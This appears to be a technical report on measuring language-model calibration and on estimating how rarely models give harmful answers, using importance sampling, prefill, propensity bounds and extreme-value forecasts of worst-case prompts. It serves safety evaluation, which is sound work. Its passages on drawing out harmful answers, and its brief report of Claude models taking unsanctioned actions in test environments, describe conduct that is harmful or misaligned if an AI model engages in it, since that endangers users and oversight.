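| Probability of the answer's tokens | Log-probabilities of generated text, with top-k to see the other options | 1 | Post-training distorts it, and it changes with the wording and the prompt |
| Probability that the model's own answer is true | Top-k log-probabilities, or repeated text samples | 2, or about 11 from text | Often close to chance |
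| Stated percentage | Text only | 1 | Overconfident, and often limited to a few values |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, ideally at temperature 1 without truncation | About 10 to 50 | Misses errors that the model repeats every time |

Early work measured confidence by the probabilities models gave to answer tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that one token stood for each answer. The probability a model gave a letter matched well with how often that letter was correct, and the match improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reported a good match for GPT-4 before post-training, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training made the match much worse.

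Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage to calibration in their own post-trained models, and setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. An evaluator can make the same adjustment if the API returns log-probabilities for all the options. The size of the problem varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing questions, answers given a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

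Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers because the evaluator has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. In the earlier example, "B) Helios" had a total probability of 0.72, but the geometric mean of its three token probabilities is 0.90. Researchers often use the geometric mean so that long answers don't look less certain just because they are long. Neither number is the probability that the model will name Helios across all possible wordings.

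Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "True" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. An evaluator who has only the model's text can estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes both the log-probability version and the repeated-sampling version.

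P(True) has a mixed record. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For Phi-2, a small open-weight model, P(True) had Brier scores of 0.20 to 0.21, while the likelihoods of the answer options had scores of 0.23 or 0.27, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. P(True) also scored better than the likelihoods for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but its Brier score of at least 0.36 was far above the 0.25 limit for calibrated confidence. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. For one of them, a Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507, while a stated percentage scored 0.812.

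Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is the easiest method, but the answers may carry little information. In one experiment in Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), more than 98% of the confidence ratings from Google's Gemma 4 31B were 100. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

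Log-probabilities can make a model's stated confidence finer-grained. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reading the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow "0." and using them to take a weighted average of the midpoints of the ranges the digits stand for. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85, or 0.92. An evaluator who sees only the model's text can ask for its confidence several times and average the replies.

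### Agreement and semantic entropy

To measure agreement, an evaluator has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose a model answers the question about the Greek sun ten times. Seven answers are Helios, in three wordings that appear three, two and two times. Two are Sol and one is Sun. The agreement is 0.7 if the evaluator groups answers by meaning but 0.3 if by exact wording.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning and then measure how widely they spread. They use a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, and put the two in one cluster if so. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

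SE = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the probability that the answer to prompt x falls in cluster c. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread across more meanings. For the ten samples above it is 0.80, compared with 1.56 if each distinct wording forms its own cluster.

The standard version estimates P(c | x) from the log-probabilities of the sampled answers. GPT-4 didn't expose log-probabilities at the time of the experiments, so the researchers also devised a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each cluster, and it performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of tasks and open-weight models, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning. The models date from around 2023, but the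 comparison between the two versions is still the most direct evidence that log-probabilities add little to this method.

Semantic entropy doesn't give a probability of being right, so an evaluator who wants an ECE or a Brier score needs another measure, such as the share of samples in the largest cluster. It also can't detect an error the model makes every time. If a model learned a common misconception in training, every sample may repeat it, and the entropy will then be zero.

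### Comparisons on models that answer directly

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that post-trained models' stated percentages were usually better calibrated than their probabilities. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 for stated percentages and 0.078 for probabilities, and GPT-3.5 had 0.068 and 0.140. But the study estimated these probabilities from how often each answer appeared in ten samples, because many of the models didn't return log-probabilities, so it was comparing two text-only methods. For Claude, it also sampled with top-p at 0.7, which tends to inflate agreement between samples.

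Stated percentages didn't always improve calibration. Claude 1 did worse with them on science questions, with an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-4 still had an ECE of 0.350 with stated percentages.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used token probabilities to test five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. Each model gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage in the same reply. Kim and Kang then computed the token probability of that same answer after different prompts.

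| Confidence, average of 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token rows have almost the same ECE for opposite reasons. Average confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was always too high. On each metric, changing the prompt clearly reversed whether token probabilities or stated percentages did better in 8 of the 20 combinations. A claim that one method beats the other therefore means little without the full prompt.

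The original prompt gave the best ranking of answers, and an API that returns log-probabilities for generated text provides the values needed for that ranking. Log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies are needed only to repeat the measurement after other prompts.

Kumaran's results also favour token probabilities for models that answer directly. Kumaran gave four such models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, two multiple-choice tests. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Kumaran then asked each model whether to show its answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

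Kumaran separated the two signals by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. When the model gave its confidence on a scale of verbal labels, the remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly predicts whether the model will stand by its answer, which is different from calibration.

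Token probabilities may need calibration before they are useful. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that a measure built from them had lower Brier and log losses than printed percentages on the same professional texts. Before calibration, however, the raw entropy of the model's words had almost no correlation with the uncertainty the researchers wanted to measure.

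### Comparisons on reasoning models

Token probabilities lose most of their advantage once a model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has often determined the answer by the time the model writes it. Kumaran could compare token probabilities with stated confidence in seven combinations of reasoning model and test, using Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four of them.

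In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared three text-only methods on three open-weight reasoning models and 17 tasks. The first averages the confidence percentages stated in the runs that gave the most common answer. The second measures agreement, the share of runs that gave that answer, and the third takes the mean of the first two. The table gives the AUROC of each.

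| Method | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated percentage, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mean of both, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two runs of the combined method beat eight runs of either signal alone on 14 of the 17 tasks, and on average in each of the three fields. This is probably because two runs can only agree or disagree, so agreement sorts the questions into just two groups, and the stated percentages then rank the questions within each group. Using two runs instead of eight also saves a lot of money. With two runs each, agreement beat stated percentages only on the law task (0.614 to 0.585) and on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems (0.826 to 0.672).

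Del and colleagues measured only ranking, and a method can rank answers well while its percentages are far off. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measures calibration itself. The researchers took the majority answer from several runs and averaged the stated confidence of the runs that agreed with it. This gave an ECE of 0.176 on questions like those in their training data and 0.305 on other kinds. Fine-tuning the model for calibration reduced these to 0.097 and 0.182, which are still large errors for anyone taking the percentages literally.

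*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary API access to ask 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their confidence, as a percentage, on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

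Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a calibration baseline, but a perfectly calibrated model can score worse, as did the model in the earlier example that always reported 0.6 and scored 0.240. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because it is higher than any calibrated model should get.

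### What text-only access can settle

An evaluator needs only text to test whether users can trust the percentages a product gives them, because log-probabilities would measure something else. Text also works well for finding a reasoning model's likely errors and for measuring how often a model gives each of several short answers, though it takes more computation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts the computation for agreement and semantic entropy at about ten times that of a single answer, and concludes that no existing signal of this kind both takes little computation and is on a trustworthy probability scale.

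Estimating confidence from sampled text works much less well near 0 and 1. If 50 samples all agree, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the answer's probability is above 0.94. When a model answers directly, an evaluator with log-probabilities can distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 in one request. With text alone, making that distinction correctly for most questions would take about 500 samples per question. The evaluator must also check the confidences against real outcomes, and a calibrated model makes only about ten errors in 10,000 answers at 0.999. A test of that size needs 10,000 requests with log-probabilities and about 5 million without them. Both methods need 10,000 questions with reliable answers.

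An outside evaluator also can't repeat OpenAI's comparison of calibration before and after post-training on a product that offers only the finished assistant. Log-probabilities from the assistant wouldn't help, because the comparison requires access to the base model. With that access, text samples could be enough. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of answers in the largest group with accuracy. Nearly all the base models they tested, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when answering in a word or a sentence.

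Their explanation is that training on raw text penalises miscalibration. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by moving some of that probability elsewhere. For this to work, the model must predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others, so the agreement between answers understated the models' accuracy.

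## Estimating how often a model misbehaves on one prompt

The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the probability that one fixed prompt produces it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which studies risks that small tests miss but that appear once a model handles billions of requests. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a single refusal shows only that one answer was safe, and that two models that both refuse a request can differ widely in their probability of answering it harmfully.

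### Repeated sampling

Counting harmful answers is the simplest method. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose results appeared earlier, and four other models on the same 313 harmful requests. Each model generated the single answers in the table by always picking its most likely token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
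|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more.

This test took 3.13 million answers per model and still measured the rarest behaviour poorly. If a request's true rate of harmful answers is 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and none about 37% of the time. If exactly one appears, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that if none appears, the lower limit is zero however many samples the evaluator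 draws. A reported rate also means little without the sampling settings. In the paper's example, one prompt produced four harmful answers at temperature 1 and none at 0.7.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often than the model under test (the target), and then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the target gives answer y to the prompt, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The target's rate of harmful answers is

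μ = Σ_y p(y) h(y) = Σ_y q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The second expression multiplies and divides by q(y), which turns the sum into an average over the proposal's answers. The evaluator can therefore draw N answers from the proposal and calculate

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The ratio w(y) is the answer's weight. The estimate's expected value is μ if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

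Suppose a prompt has only three harmful answers, and the target gives one of them once in 10,000 runs. The proposal gives one of them in 11% of runs, and the evaluator draws 500 answers from the proposal.

| Harmful answer | Target's probability | Proposal's probability | Weight | Expected number in 500 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 25 | 0.01 |
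| Wording 2 | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Wording 3 | 0.00006 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.0001 | 0.11 | | 55 | 0.05 |

Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The estimate has a relative error of 19%. An evaluator who instead counted harmful answers sampled from the target would need about 266,000 samples to get the same error.

The evaluator runs the proposal and so knows q(y). But p(y) is the target's probability for text that another model wrote, so the evaluator can't compute the weights without scoring that text under the target. Scoring adds little work because harmless answers contribute zero whatever their weight. In the example, the evaluator has to score only the 55 harmful answers.

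Prefill combined with top-k output is a partial substitute, but it takes one request per token, so 55 answers of 200 tokens would need 11,000 requests. Most harmful answers also contain at least one token so unlikely under the target model that the API may not list it. Replacing each missing value with the lowest one listed tends to make the estimate too high, and leaving out the affected answers makes it too low, so calculating both gives a rough range.

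Importance sampling also magnifies some of the judge's mistakes. In the example, the target almost always refuses and the proposal refuses 89% of the time, so refusals have a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal as harmful, the mistake adds 1.1/500, or about 0.0022, to the estimate, which is 22 times the true rate. An evaluator should read any flagged answer with a large weight before trusting the result.

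### Why the weights can mislead

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the estimator's error into two parts. In relative terms, their formula is

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two models distribute their probability among the harmful answers. D is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor. In the example, the first term is 8.1 and the second is 10.7, so more than half of the squared error arises because the proposal produces wording 3 too rarely.

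The danger is greatest when the proposal almost never produces an important answer. Suppose the proposal's probability for wording 3 were 0.0000006 instead of 0.02, which would give that wording a weight of 100. About one evaluator in 3,300 would see that wording among 500 samples and report a rate of 0.2. The others would typically report about 0.00004, less than half the true rate. The average over all evaluators would still be correct, but that doesn't help someone who runs the test only once.

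Evaluators often check for uneven weights by calculating the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 55 harmful answers in the table, this measure is 25. If the proposal misses wording 3, the measure is 44 out of 45, which looks much better even though the estimate is worse. A low value is therefore a reason for concern, but a high one doesn't show that the proposal covers all the ways the target can misbehave. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own use of the measure.

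Long answers make the problem worse because the weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios at each token. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratio typically varies by about 10%. The expected effective sample size is then about 14% of the actual number of samples for a 200-token answer, and about two billionths of it for a 2,000-token answer.

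Angell and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. They mix some of the target's token probabilities into the proposal, so that anything the target might write has some chance of being sampled. They can also use the proposal for only the first few tokens and the target for the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under both, so their ratio is 1 and they don't affect the weight.

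### Results on open-weight models

Angell and colleagues built each proposal by altering the target so that it misbehaved more often. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests, then used one proposal per target for all requests. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the proposal gave about the same rate as 10,000 from the target. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, with 500 enough to estimate rates of around 0.0001. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, which they tested with 20 leading questions each on two of the models. It was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

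These comparisons can't validate the lowest estimates. The lowest nonzero rate that 10,000 samples can measure is 0.0001, and the comparisons left out requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low to check by counting. A reworded version of the same request had an estimated rate of 0.0015, so even an accurate estimate applies only to the exact prompt.

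Yang and colleagues solved the checking problem by choosing simpler events, such as whether a certain token appears anywhere in a text. The evaluator lets the target write normally and, at each position until the token appears, adds up the probability that it comes next. Averaged over many texts, this sum approaches the token's true rate of appearance, even if none of the texts contain it. The method needs no proposal model or scoring of outside text, but the API must return the chosen token's probability at every position, however low it is. An evaluator could use it to measure how often a model writes a particular forbidden word.

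With these reference values, Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on 319 events, some with probabilities close to one in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, and again made each proposal by altering the target's weights. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while counting would have needed about 92 million. Importance sampling reduced computation more than 800-fold on average, even when the total included training the proposal.

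Training makes the method less attractive for events that are less rare. The next table covers events in which GPT-2 writes three given words in a given order within ten tokens, and it uses the same factor-of-ten standard. A saving below 1 means that importance sampling took more computation than counting.

| True probability | Samples by counting | Samples from the proposal | Saving in computation, with training |
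|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Yang and colleagues trained a new proposal for every event, whereas Angell and colleagues used one proposal for 313 requests. This reuse probably makes the method worthwhile at rates near 0.0001. It is less clear how well either result carries over to current products. Yang and colleagues' longest texts had 50 tokens, and on ten-token texts Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as the much smaller GPT-2.

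A related method avoids importance weights but needs even more access. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the logits of a model with those of a less safe version of it. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. An outside evaluator would need the target's logits for every token of every blended answer. In their test, the method had to pick out, from requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling used the less safe version without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The test also measured only how well the method ranked requests,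 not whether its estimated rates were right.

### Scoring with an outside proposal model

An outside evaluator who can't alter the target could use a different open-weight model as the proposal and ask the provider only to score that model's samples. The estimator would still be correct on average, because the formula doesn't depend on where the proposal comes from. But neither of the two importance-sampling studies tested this. Angell and colleagues list needing the target's weights as a limitation, and leave proposals that require only prefill and output probabilities to future work.

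The main obstacle is that two separately trained models word their answers differently. If the logarithm of the probability ratio between them had a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, about 270,000 samples of a 50-token answer would be as informative as one equally weighted sample. Plain counting would often need fewer samples. For a ten-token opening, the effective sample size would be about 8% of the actual number, which is workable. If the API also accepted prefill, the outside model could write the opening and the target could finish the answer, so the evaluator would have to score only the opening. Scoring and prefill together are therefore much more useful than scoring alone.

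The two models may split the same text into different tokens, so the evaluator has to compare the probabilities of whole texts. A model can also produce one text from several token sequences, for example by writing "Helios" as one token or as "Hel" and "ios". An API that scores only the standard split therefore slightly understates the target's probability of producing the text. The evaluator should discard any of the proposal's answers that don't follow the proposal's standard split, or the estimate may count some texts more than once. The evaluator must also treat the end of the answer the same way in both probabilities, and the API has to score the text as the assistant's answer, not as part of the user's message.

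Hidden reasoning is harder to handle. Angell and colleagues describe, but didn't test, an extension to reasoning models. Each weight would be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the reasoning and the answer together. The provider would have to accept reasoning written by another model and return the log-probability of that reasoning. Even then, the weights would probably be useless for reasoning thousands of tokens long, unless the proposal stayed extremely close to the target.

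Scoring can also give a guaranteed minimum for the rate without a proposal model. The probabilities of different harmful answers add up, so the total for any collection of them can't exceed the target's true rate. In the example, an evaluator who knew only wordings 1 and 2 could score them and conclude that the rate is at least 0.00004. Nazeri and colleagues use this principle, searching for harmful answers with the help of the model's internal activations. The minimum is valid however the evaluator finds the texts, as long as none is the opening of another.

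For long answers, this minimum is usually too small to be useful, because each exact wording has a tiny probability. The minimum is more useful if the judge can recognise harm from the first few tokens. Every continuation of a harmful opening then counts as harmful, so the evaluator can add up the probabilities of harmful openings instead of full answers.

### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the propensity bound, which is less sensitive to extreme weights. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce used it to guide an automated search for realistic prompts that bring out rare behaviour in Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all open-weight models. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*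 that such a search gets very little feedback when the behaviour almost never occurs, and that sampling from a separate proposal model makes the feedback smoother.

If s(y) is a score above 0 and at most 1 for how well an answer meets the criterion, a bound of this kind follows from the importance-sampling formula:

log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

E_p and E_q are averages over answers from the target and the proposal. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the worked example, an evaluator could keep only the harmful answers, give each a score of 1 and divide the proposal's probabilities by 0.11 to allow for the discarded answers. The bound is then 0.000069, below the true rate of 0.0001. The more the two models differ in how they distribute probability among harmful answers, the further the bound falls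 below the true rate.

The bound requires the same access as importance sampling. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the bound as a training signal and describes a correction for how likely the proposal's answers are under the target. Computing that correction requires either scoring the answers with the target model or having a copy of it.

In principle, an evaluator could use prefill instead of scoring here. The bound uses log p(y) directly, so the evaluator could insert the unbiased estimates from inverse binomial sampling. This works less well for importance weights, which need p(y) itself, because converting a noisy estimate of log p(y) back into a probability makes it too high on average. Even for the bound, prefill may take too many samples to be useful. If one opening token with a probability of 0.0001 accounts for nearly all of the harmful answer's low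 probability, the evaluator needs 10,000 tries on average to get past that token, about as many as it takes to see one harmful answer by plain sampling.

### What text alone can reach

*Propensity Inference* (2026) used ordinary sampling to measure how often several Claude models, which are closed, took unsanctioned actions in 11 test environments. Claude Opus 4.5 took none in nine of them. Each of those nine had only 182 to 503 runs, so the 3/n bound rules out only rates above 1.6% for the smallest sample and 0.6% for the largest. If the prompt varied between runs in an environment, these limits apply to the average rate across the variants, not to the rate on any one prompt.

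An evaluator with many prompts can save samples by stopping early on those that seem unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of the 313 requests had no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Dropping every request that had none after the first 1,000 would have saved at least 2.3 million of the 3.13 million samples. However, the guarantee for the dropped requests would be weaker, since their rates could be as high as 0.003 instead of 0.0003. This rule would also drop about 90% of requests with a true rate of 0.0001, so it is better for finding the worst prompts than for showing that the others are safe.

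For the promising prompts, the evaluator can sample until a fixed number of harmful answers has appeared. If the tenth harmful answer appears on sample n, then 9/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate of harmful answers, with a relative error of about a third. This takes about 1,000 samples if the rate is 0.01 and 100,000 if it is 0.0001.

The evaluator can also cut answers short. If the first 20 tokens of a 200-token answer are enough to recognise a refusal, the evaluator can skip the other 180, although this misses answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. This saving may disappear on models with hidden reasoning.

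Prefill can reduce the number of samples by more, without any log-probabilities. Suppose 1% of openings are not refusals, and 1% of the answers that continue from them are harmful. The evaluator could sample 1,000 openings, keep the ten or so that are not refusals and have the target continue each one 100 times. If those openings are equally risky, these 2,000 requests estimate the overall rate of 0.0001 with a relative error of about 46%. Plain counting would need about 48,000 samples to be as accurate. The estimate leaves out harmful answers that start as refusals, and it is less accurate if a few openings account for most of the risk. Outside evaluators can't use this method on the newest Claude models, which reject prefill.

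Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar step-by-step method to prompts, using only text. They generate random artificial prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, and change them slightly to find even more extreme answers. If a tenth of the prompts tested at each of three successive severity levels pass, the combined probability is 0.001. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers.

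The method needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of an answer, because it works through intermediate levels that a "harmful" or "harmless" label doesn't provide. It also assumes that the same prompt always produces the same answer. It therefore estimates the share of artificial prompts that lead to a behaviour, which can't replace an estimate of how often a single prompt leads to it.

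## Forecasting the worst response across many prompts

An estimate for one prompt doesn't cover untested prompts. A safety test may use 1,000 prompts, while a deployed model receives millions, and much of the risk can come from the few worst prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 reliably draws out dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing every such prompt, but a million prompts in deployment will include about ten.

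Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from tests in which the model may never misbehave. Even when a model refuses every test prompt, some prompts are more likely than others to elicit a harmful answer. The researchers measure this elicitation probability for each prompt, look at how steeply the highest probabilities rise, and extend the trend to a larger number of prompts.

### Three measures of risk

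Suppose a deployment has n prompts, and prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

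Two deployments can have the same aggregate risk and differ greatly on the other measures:

| A million prompts | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency above 0.5 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.63 |
| One prompt has p = 0.63, the others 0 | 0.63 | 1 in a million | 0.63 |

In the first deployment, no single prompt is dangerous, but someone will probably still get a harmful answer.

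### Extending the line of highest scores

The forecasts depend on Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. A test of 1,000 prompts gives rough values for Q(100) and Q(1,000), but none for Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share falls in nearly a straight line once ψ is high enough:

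log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 prompts, these ten run from about the 1-in-100 prompt to the 1-in-1,000 prompt. Let ψₙ be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so the left side of the equation is −log n:

−log n = aψₙ + b, and therefore ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the final formula with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the previous step. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign, as this report does. Reversing the score then gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

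Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52.

| Prompt | p | −log p | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, measured | 0.000001 | 13.82 | −2.626 |
| 1 in 1,000, measured | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.220 |
| 1 in 10,000, forecast | 0.0022 | 6.14 | −1.815 |
| 1 in 100,000, forecast | 0.017 | 4.09 | −1.409 |

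Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.405 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. The forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt is about 1.7%. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99.6%.

An evaluator who drew 100 text samples per prompt would almost surely have no usable data for the regression. If the ten highest prompts lie on this line, their elicitation probabilities add up to about 0.00017, which leaves a 98% chance that all 100,000 samples in the test would be harmless. An observed rate of zero has a score of minus infinity, so it can't go into the regression. Seeing one harmful answer from the 1-in-100 prompt would take a million samples on average, and the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which prompts needed that many.

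### Results on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous information. The researchers removed any prompt that already contained the key term of the answer. They used several stand-ins for harm, including one for a separate test of misaligned choices, and these need different kinds of access. (A forward pass is one run of the network over a text.)

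| Measured quantity | Access needed | Work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed sentence containing the information | Scoring | One forward pass |
| Probability of the key term, given the start of that sentence | Scoring, or prefill with top-k log-probabilities | One forward pass |
| Probability of the misaligned option in a two-way choice | Top-k log-probabilities, with the start of the answer prefilled | One forward pass |
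| Share of sampled answers that contain the key term | Text only | 100 to 500 answers |

The researchers tested worst-query risk with the fixed sentences on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude but hardly improved the baseline.

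Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

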